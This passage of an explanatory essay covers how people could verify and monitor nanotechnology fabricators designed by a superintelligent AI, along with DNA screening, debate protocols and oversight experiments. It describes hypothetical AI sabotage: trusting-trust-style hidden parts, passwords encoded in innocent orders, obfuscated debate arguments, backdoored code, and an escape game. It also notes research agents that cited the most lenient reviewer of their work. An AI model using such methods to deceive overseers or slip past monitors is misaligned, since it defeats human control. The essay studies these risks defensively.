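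A cheaper method is to have the chip test itself. It runs through a set of inputs and condenses its answers into a short number, the signature, which should match the signature of a good chip. With a 32-bit signature, a random fault has about a one in four billion chance of producing the right number. But the paper explains that an attacker can design a Trojan so that the signature still comes out right. Adding special circuits to detect Trojans has a similar weakness, since whoever alters the chip can also alter those circuits.

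At the atomic scale, inspection would be far harder. In 2017, researchers used an electron microscope to locate about 23,000 atoms in a particle of iron and platinum. Freitas's blood cell has about 18 billion atoms, nearly 800,000 times as many, and most are light atoms, which are harder to see. A scanning tunnelling microscope maps only a surface, so inspectors would have to strip away about 11,000 layers of atoms to map a diamond object one micron thick.

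Atomic precision would help inspectors by making most copies of a device identical. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's projection that assemblers could keep errors to one in a trillion. If building the blood cell took one operation per atom, about one cell in 55 would have an atom out of place. Biologists already photograph hundreds of thousands of frozen copies of a protein from different angles and combine the blurry pictures into a sharp one. Inspectors could do the same with the parts of a molecular machine, as long as the parts were thin enough for electrons to pass through. This would be a good way to catch a change that the factory made to every copy. But a change to one copy in a million would disappear in the average, and a saboteur might need to alter only one copy of a self-replicating device.

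### How many experiments would the AI need?

People would have more time to test if the AI had to experiment too. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it would have to. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because others have studied every part on it. Nobody has a catalogue of well-studied parts for nanomachines. The laws of physics cover such machines in principle, but simulating a large one directly from them is impossible in practice. So the AI would need excellent laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports on how each one failed. It couldn't easily gather this knowledge in secret, because experiments on other things reveal little about nanomachines.

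The post concludes that people could delay the technology by years if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world. *Contra EY* similarly expects an AI to depend on humans to carry out physical research for a very long time.

Yudkowsky replied that people who reasoned like this in 2008 thought even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, and then AlphaFold did it without being superintelligent. The author answered that proteins are a simplified case, because they consist of a few regular building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape doesn't tell you what it does. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years. Its success shows how much a machine can learn from data, but no comparable collection exists for diamond gears.

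Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website. They concede that fast thinkers sometimes have to wait. If a shopping trip takes three hours and two of them are travel, a vehicle ten times as fast only cuts the trip to 72 minutes. But they think a superintelligence could avoid most of the waiting. Sometimes existing data already contain the answer. For example, Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of gravity years before anyone tested it during an eclipse. The AI could also find quicker tests, run many rough ones in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

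If a design has 100 new parts and each has a 99 per cent chance of behaving as predicted, the chance that they all will is only about 37 per cent, which favours the sceptics. But if the AI can try twenty different designs, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88 per cent. The second calculation assumes that the designs fail independently, but they would all fail if the AI were wrong about some piece of chemistry that all twenty use.

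Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, is less convincing. They point out that it finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and that most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with better methods. It still took thirteen years. A superintelligence might develop such methods much faster, but the example doesn't show that the delay would be small.

The sceptical post lists developments that would weaken its case, including automated factories, better robots and more research on nanomachines. Some of this has begun. The AI at Oak Ridge arranged its 37 molecules with only occasional human help, and CBN's experiments have answered a few of the chemical questions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests making disputes like this less vague by choosing one precisely defined technology, stating the AI's abilities and equipment, and estimating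 how long development would take. Nobody on either side has done this for a fabricator in enough detail to settle the dispute.

Verification also depends on how many experiments people need. An AI might be right about a design after ten experiments, while its human reviewers would need ten thousand to have good grounds for believing it. If the AI depends on human laboratories, the reviewers get some of this evidence along the way, but they may not be able to use much of it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one shortcut in which an AI combines many complicated tests in a single experiment. The results would be hard to interpret, but a fast mind could untangle them with little effort. People could carry out every step of such an experiment and learn almost nothing. They would have to insist on simpler experiments of their own and accept the extra time.

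### When trial and error fails

Even plenty of time and data may not be enough. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. He thinks this works well in most fields, and that the dangerous cases are those where people can't see what went wrong.

This sometimes happens because people reward whoever hides the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon make the software fail silently, so customers have as much trouble as before but the executive no longer hears about it. Something similar could happen if reviewers kept returning a nanotechnology design to the AI until it passed their tests. This process would remove the faults the tests detect and leave the others, and even an honest AI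 that learned from the feedback could drift towards designs with faults the tests miss. Reviewers could reduce this risk by keeping some tests and their results secret from the AI.

Companies hide problems all the time and humanity has survived, which is a fair objection. Wentworth answers that it survived only because killing everyone was very difficult with twentieth-century technology.

People may also lack the knowledge to see that a test is dangerous. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger run water through a heap of dung and mix what comes out with charcoal and sulphur. One AI warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, and to test their claims, he would have to follow a procedure he doesn't understand and make explosives in his own yard.

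He could, however, make a thimbleful and light it from a distance. Starting small is sensible with most unfamiliar substances because a small amount usually does little harm. It protects much less against a device that copies itself, because a single device can produce many more.

Wentworth also discusses leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. He argues that no laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people's minds, because the harm appeared only after decades of use on a huge scale. He is right about the full extent of the harm, but there were early warnings. Five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died from the additive in 1924, and the next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the exhaust would poison the public too gradually for anyone to notice. The United States didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

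## Could a fabricator be made safe by monitoring what it is told to make?

Drug approval covers one substance, which every later tablet contains, but an approved fabricator could be asked to build something different for each customer. For it to be safe, either someone has to judge every job or the machine has to be incapable of doing the dangerous ones.

A lapse in monitoring would also do more harm than it does with other machines, because a fabricator can make more fabricators. If each took 10,000 seconds to build a copy, the figure from *Nanosystems*, one unrestricted machine could become more than a million in a little over two days, given enough feedstock and power.

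### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A monitor that checks each job before the fabricator runs it could block a list of forbidden products and allow everything else. The fabricator would stay useful because people could make new things without asking permission. But the list can only include dangers that somebody has already recognised. There are also too many possible designs to list individually. Even a cube ten blocks on a side, with two kinds of block to choose from at each position, has 2^1000 possible designs, or about 10^301. The list would have to describe types of product instead, and software would have to identify the type from an unfamiliar design. That is hard when the danger depends on how the product is used, since the same small pump could deliver insulin or poison.

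With a permitted list, the machine makes only designs that someone has approved. Reviewers can still make mistakes, as the chemists did with the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, but a dangerous design no longer gets through just because nobody thought to forbid it. Approval would be slow, however. If people submitted a million designs and each took a reviewer a week, the work would take about 20,000 person-years.

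In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder (2003), who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, propose a household factory the size of a microwave oven that makes only permitted designs. The simplest version would have a fixed set of designs built in and no way to add more, which they call fairly reliable but not very useful. They prefer a factory that stays connected to a central controller and must get permission for each job. New designs could then join the library later, and each could carry conditions. For example, a medical tool might require a doctor's request, and only the inventor could make a design still under development. A factory that lost its connection would disable itself permanently.

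The factory would recognise approved designs by their digital signatures. The approving body uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the design file, and the factory checks it with a matching public key. Changing one bit of the file makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that the design came from the approving body and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't show that the body was right to approve it.

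Experience with consumer electronics suggests that such a control system could be broken, although Phoenix and Treder had thought it could be virtually unbreakable. Sony used signatures to control which software its PlayStation 3 would run. The mathematics was sound, but Sony reused a number that should have been random for each signature, and in 2010 hackers showed that this let them calculate the secret key. The result was pirated games, but a similar failure in a fabricator could let it make unrestricted copies of itself.

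According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler thinks the most effective safeguard is to build factories that can make only a narrow range of products, and to widen that range carefully over time. He argues that converting one into a weapons factory would be very difficult without tools as capable as the general-purpose factory the converter wanted. A thief who stole the signing key would gain little from a machine that could only make fibre. The drawback is that people would need many specialised machines and would give up much of what makes a fabricator attractive. Drexler considers ensuring that people build only safe factories to be mainly an institutional problem.

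### Approving the parts

Phoenix and Treder also proposed a way to avoid reviewing every product from scratch. Designers would combine ready-made blocks of up to a billion atoms, 1,000 on a side, in any arrangement. A block might contain a tiny motor or a computer. As long as no block contained machinery for mechanosynthesis, no arrangement of blocks would be a new kind of fabricator. Software could then check a product's stored energy, mechanical strength and computing power, and human reviewers could concentrate on the few designs that remained worrying.

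Limiting a fabricator to a permitted list of parts is a clever compromise. Designers could make more products from a few hundred blocks than they could ever use, and reviewers could spend years studying each block. The list would also make it more practical to prove that a product can't build another fabricator, because people would examine the blocks and the joints between them instead of every possible arrangement of carbon and hydrogen.

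The protection, though, comes from what the blocks contain, not from their size. A diamond block 1,000 atoms on a side would be about 180 nanometres wide. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory that makes 200-nanometre blocks and joins eight at a time into larger ones, doubling the width 19 times to produce a block about ten centimetres across. Phoenix notes that a 200-nanometre block is big enough to hold a simple computer processor, or an entire assembler of a kind that Merkle had proposed. One block with undisclosed contents could therefore defeat the scheme. Even if every block matched its catalogue description, people could use motors, computers and strong plates to build a military drone. Phoenix and Treder accept that weapons would need further limits.

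### Machines that cannot work alone

Other restrictions would apply to the molecular devices themselves. Early designs for self-copying machines, including Drexler's assembler of 1986, carried a complete set of their own plans. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle prefer the broadcast architecture, in which one central computer sends each instruction to many simple devices at once, for example as pressure pulses in the surrounding fluid. Each device carries out the step and waits for the next. It stores no plans, so it can't continue when the signal stops.

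This also makes monitoring easier, because every instruction passes through one computer that people can keep in a locked room. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a cell, whose nucleus sends messenger RNA to as many as ten million ribosomes. But ribosomes make viral proteins just as readily as the cell's own when a virus supplies the RNA. Another transmitter could similarly take control of devices that obey any broadcast, so the devices would need some way to reject its signals.

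A second restriction is to make the fabricator depend on a feedstock, fuel or component that doesn't exist in nature, like the germanium cartridge in the earlier example. Freitas and Merkle describe a system that combines this restriction with broadcasting. Tiny robotic arms on one surface assemble arms on another, and their number doubles repeatedly. The doubling stops if the arms no longer receive power or control signals from outside, or the parts that people make for them by the methods of the chip industry.

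A fabricator that needs a rare ingredient from a licensed supplier is much easier to control, but it is less useful in remote villages, and usefulness in such places is one of the technology's main attractions. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that people in places without industry could feed a factory with common local materials, after a chemical processor had extracted the elements it needed, and that air could supply some of them.

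Freitas and Merkle also want designs that cannot evolve. Living things evolve because some copying errors leave an organism that still works, and occasionally one that works better. The Foresight Guidelines, safety principles that both men helped draft around 2000, suggest encrypting any plans a self-copying device carries. With suitable encryption, a wrong digit that might otherwise have made one rod slightly longer would scramble the whole blueprint, and the copy would not function. The guidelines also call for audit trails, termination dates and control signals that run through the whole device, so that no piece can operate separately. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines perhaps a bit too cautious, but added that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with their rules for genetic engineering.

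These are good protections against accidents and would make misuse harder, but they do much less against the designer. A termination date doesn't protect anyone if the AI has built in a way to ignore it, and someone has to check that the device stores no plans. Drexler estimates that a computer with a few megabytes of storage could fit into a cubic micron, so a saboteur could hide one in a speck far too small to see.

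### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Nobody has monitored a fabricator, but companies that make DNA to order have screened their orders for years. A customer sends a sequence as a text file and receives the molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how suppliers usually screen an order. They compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer is suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order.

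Screening of DNA orders relies mostly on a list of forbidden sequences. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, software under the 2024 US framework compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with known sequences. It flagged a stretch if the best match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had exactly the same sequence. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without this exception suppliers would spend much of their time investigating orders for genes that all bacteria need.

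Screening against a list of known hazards is less likely to catch a sequence that does the same harm but looks different. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported that screening tools had missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that after an update the tools caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work.

Regulators had planned to address this by asking what a sequence does. Less than two weeks before such a standard was due to take effect in October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on applying it had not appeared. The government replaced the framework a few weeks later. The delay is understandable because biologists often can't tell what an unfamiliar sequence does, as was the case with the enzyme system that Claude found.

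### Who has to screen

American screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how it became a condition of federal research funding, until a 2025 executive order withdrew the requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. The White House issued a replacement policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.

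Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and stage realistic attacks to test both the software and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately, for up to five years.

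The new policy's rules for benchtop machines are the closest thing yet to a law for fabricators. These machines print DNA inside a laboratory, where no supplier reviews the order. The policy requires them to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Phoenix and Treder proposed almost the same arrangement for nanofactories 23 years earlier.

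The rules don't cover laboratories and companies without federal money, which may buy from anyone. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to them, and bills in both chambers would do so. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes several biosecurity researchers who welcomed the policy but had reservations. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about customers who split their orders among suppliers, since no single supplier would then know what the whole was for. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work.

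The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. That would be especially useful in China, which has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk.

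Coverage matters because a customer needs only one careless supplier. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent screened, a customer who tried ten suppliers at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting suspicious orders also helps, because the FBI could get involved after the first refusal, before the customer reached a second supplier.

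Screening still seems worth having. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), an advocacy report, cites a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every pound spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on guesses about how often screening would prevent an attack, but the costs are modest, and free software is available.

### From DNA to fabricators

DNA suppliers can compare orders with a catalogue of dangerous organisms built up over a century of medicine. No such catalogue exists for dangerous nanomachines, and even if one did, a superintelligent AI could design things that resemble nothing on it. A customer who orders DNA also still needs skill and equipment to turn it into a weapon, whereas a fabricator could deliver the finished weapon.

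In other respects, a fabricator would be easier to monitor than DNA synthesis. Its job file specifies the whole product, whereas a DNA supplier may receive an order for one fragment of an unknown project. The first fabricators would also be few, so governments could require a monitor in every machine from the beginning, which they failed to do with benchtop DNA printers.

Screening by function would produce many false alarms. Suppose one job in a million is dangerous, and the monitor catches 97 per cent of dangerous jobs but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million jobs, it would probably flag the dangerous one, along with about 10,000 harmless ones that people would have to investigate. They would soon be tempted to approve flagged jobs without much thought. Phoenix and Treder's approved blocks would help because they limit what a harmless job can look like.

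Monitoring would also let somebody learn what everyone was making. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that preventing attacks that use advanced nanotechnology would require molecular-level checks in small laboratories with general-purpose equipment. They compare the amount of monitoring to that of a pervasive surveillance state. To limit abuse, they suggest a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to any human unless a job meets criteria agreed on beforehand.

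The network would need very secure software. Peterson and colleagues think computer scientists have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the obstacle is the enormous quantity of insecure software already in use, which nobody wants to rebuild. Fabricators don't have that problem yet, so their makers could begin with secure foundations. This is much more practical now than when the three wrote, because formal proofs have become easier to produce.

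### "Controls that who wrote?"

All of this assumes that the monitor works as the people who installed it intended. The LessWrong critic doubted this and asked who would write the controls. If the AI that designed the fabricator also designed its monitor, the monitor might reject dangerous jobs from terrorists but accept them from the AI.

Reading the monitor's program may not be enough to show that the monitor can be trusted. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Programmers write in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler that translates nearly everything correctly but adds a secret way in whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords.

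Anyone who read the compiler's source text would find that trick, so he added another. Programmers normally use the existing version of a compiler to translate the next one. Thompson's compiler would recognise its own source text and insert both tricks into the new version. He could then delete them from the text. The source of both the password program and the compiler would be clean, but every new compiler would still contain both tricks. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

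A fabricator that builds other fabricators poses much the same problem as a compiler that compiles other compilers. Suppose an AI supplies a working fabricator and a complete set of plans with nothing hidden in them. People check the plans thoroughly and use the machine to build a second one. If the first machine adds a hidden part to everything it recognises as a fabricator, the second will have that part too, and so will all its descendants. Further study of the plans would not reveal the part, because it isn't in them.

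### Wheeler's comparison and independent controls

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a good defence for software. Suppose people distrust a compiler, A, but have its source text, S, and a second compiler, T, from elsewhere. They first use T to translate S, producing a new compiler, X. The machine code of X will differ from that of A because T translates differently, but X should do the same job because it came from the same text. They then use X to translate S again, producing Y.

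If A contains no trap and was produced by compiling S with the same compiler, Y should match A bit for bit, because both result from applying the rules in S to S itself. If A contains a trap that isn't in S, Y won't contain it, and the comparison will show a difference. T can have faults, provided it doesn't contain the same trap. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

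The method could work well for a fabricator's control software, since people already have compilers that are much older than any superintelligent AI. It is far harder to apply to the fabricator's hardware. People would need a second fabricator from a source unrelated to the AI that designed the first. They would also have to compare the results atom by atom, whereas a computer can compare two files in a moment.

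A more practical answer to the critic is to keep the AI away from the monitor. The monitor doesn't have to be nanotechnology, so human engineers could write a small program that checks signatures and block lists, prove its main properties, and run it on ordinary chips outside the fabricator. They could use old chips, which Puschner's team found easier to inspect for planted changes. With the broadcast architecture, this human-made computer would also be the fabricator's only source of instructions.

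The AI's devices would still have to obey the monitor. An AI intent on sabotage could design them to recognise a password hidden in an innocent-looking order. A 64-bit password needs only 64 places in a product where either of two blocks would do, and a chair made of trillions of blocks would have plenty. If the AI later submitted a chair design containing the password, human reviewers might approve and sign it, and the monitor would pass the password on to the devices. People could make this harder by accepting only a description of the chair, not the AI's instruction files, and having their own software choose at random wherever the choice made no difference.

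That wouldn't stop devices that act without a password, for example on a timer. People could look for unauthorised work by comparing the weight of the feedstock with that of the product and waste. An ordinary laboratory balance might detect a missing milligram of carbon. But a shell with as many atoms as Freitas's artificial blood cell would weigh less than a trillionth of a gram, so a milligram would be enough to make nearly three billion of them.

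## Could other AI systems find the flaws that people miss?

A team of chemists could spend years checking a fabricator with millions of parts without finishing. AI systems could do most of the searching for them. People would not have to trust an AI checker, as long as it had to point to a specific flaw. If it reported that one bond in the artificial blood cell has a barrier of 1.3 eV, not the 1.7 eV in the plans, chemists could test the claim by heating some empty shells. A false report would take them an afternoon to rule out. Christiano was describing this kind of help when he observed that flaws are easy to confirm.

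A checker's report of no flaws is harder to interpret than a report of a specific flaw, because it gives people no specific claim to test. Its value as evidence depends on what people know about how often the checker finds flaws of the relevant kind. This problem arises even when checkers do their best, and checkers that cooperated with the designer would add another.

### How a debate would work

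Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems of similar ability should argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. Each system earns a reward in training when it wins. The method, called debate, depends on the honest side being able to keep challenging the weakest point of a false argument until the dispute narrows to something the judge can check.

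*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI objects that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes one step, a library call, saying the library doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge can now look up the version number and decide who was right without reading the program.

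### What the complexity results promise

Debate extends the idea of a certificate. A single message settles a problem in NP, such as the one about the six weights. Some questions have no known short certificate, but two opponents can still settle them. One example is whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. A full proof would have to give White's answer to every possible move by Black throughout the game. But if two perfect players play the position out once, a judge who knows only the rules can see who won, and therefore who had the winning position.

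*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the formal result that debate can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the problem's length. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most experts believe, many more problems.

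The PSPACE result assumes perfect players, so it doesn't show that people could supervise an AI on any problem in PSPACE. A strong player who sometimes blunders can lose a winning position, which would leave the judge with the wrong answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on supervising stronger AI systems should centre on learning instead. That seems sensible, because a real debater has only the skill it learned in training.

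### Arguments too long to refute

The assumption of perfect players hides a serious problem, which is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments.

If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. To defend this, it divides all the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten statements is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that the honest debater has guessed correctly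 every time is about one in a million.

An AI's safety case for a fabricator could have the same structure. It might consist of a million separate statements, each saying that a particular pair of surfaces never reacts. An experienced critic could be quite sure that such a long list contains a mistake but be unable to find it. The judge would then have only the critic's suspicion to weigh against a case that seemed to give a reason for everything.

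An earlier proposal by some of the same researchers avoids this by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For software, this means documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. The dishonest debater can no longer rely on parts of the argument it hasn't worked out, but the method gives up most of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

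### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol has the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the false claim. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false among them. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The further off the estimator's figures were, the larger the prover's reward, provided it named the right direction.

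Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, only one of them false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can give each part a 90 per cent chance of being true while giving the whole claim almost no chance. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate itself.

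The main theorem shows that an honest prover can expect to win against any estimator if it can answer all its smaller claims and its argument is stable. It also shows that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with effort not much greater than the prover's. Keeping the effort that low depends on splitting the argument into few parts at a time, because the estimator's work contains a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

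An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend on a few details. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug show that it works, when two thirds of them do. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is the safer mistake to make with a fabricator.

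An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the six authors found and fixed it.

### When every part has to be right

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure and strengthens the guarantee. The first debater again splits its claim into parts and states which are true. The second can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and wins the debate if the objection is correct. If it doesn't object, it picks one part at random, using a formula that favours the parts that matter most, and the debate continues there. Honesty is now the best policy for each side on each separate question, whatever the other side does, whereas the older theorem guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions.

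If ρ is the sensitivity and the argument has d levels, each run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim. Suppose an argument splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, and each claim depends on a majority of its parts, two thirds of which are supposed to be true. The bottom level has 99^3 parts, or about 970,000. If ρ is 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 190 runs would catch it 95 per cent of the time.

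This is much less useful for safety claims. "No part of this fabricator is harmful" is false if even one of the 99 statements about its parts is false. For claims like this, ρ equals the number of parts, so the expected number of runs is also about 970,000 and people might as well examine everything. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if the debaters can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. A critic that understands the chemistry well enough to see the flaw can still go straight to it, but debate doesn't help a critic that can't see the flaw and has to search for it at length.

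The same mathematics is a reason to ask the designer for redundancy. Drexler's bridge has ten cables and needs five. If a saboteur has fitted enough cutters to bring it down, at least six cables must have one, so an inspector who examines three cables at random has only a 1 in 30 chance of missing them all. This calculation doesn't assume that the cables fail independently, as the calculation of how long the bridge should last does, but it does assume that the bridge can fall only if its cables fail. A molecular device might have many ways to cause harm.

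### Debate with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 judges who were not experts in the subjects. The questions were about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, and each question had one true and one false answer. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers, taking three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one answer and replied to the judge's questions, accuracy didn't improve.

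Debate clearly helped, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The best result came from groups of people whose weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, still wrong about a third of the time. Debate could be a valuable way to train an AI over thousands of questions, but that error rate would be alarming in the final decision on one fabricator.

When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges made no significant difference. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they switched more often when they were wrong.

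*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings about debate come from experiments in which the debaters could read a source text and the judge could not. Reviewers of a fabricator would instead have the full plans but be unable to understand them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging, because its judges saw both the problem and the proposed answer, and a critic's argument still helped them. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate helps in such cases only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superintelligent AI would presumably meet that condition.

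*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that the models work out their disagreements and give the judge an agreed answer to verify. This method beat ordinary debate on three sets of expert-level questions. It is good for removing honest errors, but it takes away the opponent a judge would want if the designer were hiding something.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps a single AI adviser but tries to limit its influence. In earlier experiments, people who relied on one adviser often made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Under the proposed protocol, people accept a claim only because it has passed checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. If ten independent checks each passed a false claim half the time, all ten would pass it about once in a thousand times.

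### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI being overseen. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured general ability by Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent.

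For each game, the researchers fitted lines showing how skill on each side rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how well a weaker overseer would do against a system 400 points stronger. The overseer could work through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to succeed, and the estimates assume the best number of links.

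| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pass as an ordinary villager while eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimate, but a judge who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the estimate shows hardly any benefit at that gap. Backdoor Code most closely resembles reviewing a nanotechnology design. The attacker took a competition-level program and added a flaw that had to pass the original tests, produce a wrong output on an input the attacker chose, and go unnoticed by the overseer. General ability helped attackers more than it helped overseers. Smarter attackers were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked,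 but they were no better at hiding a working one.

These numbers are rough. The models are now old, the researchers had to instruct them to misbehave, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. There is also no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to be only 400 points ahead, and the estimated success rates mostly fall as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues also stress that failures accumulate. If oversight works 90 per cent of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of getting through seven rounds without a failure is less than half.

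### AI critics of code and research

Current AI systems are quite good at raising objections. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents spent six days on research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. Human reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had already raised many of the same problems. One paper went through ten rounds of self-review without receiving a recommendation to accept it.

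The agents mostly failed to act on the criticism. They gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. They were also too mild when reviewing their own work, mostly recommending a weak rejection where people rejected it outright. A designer AI should therefore have no say in which reviews of its work count.

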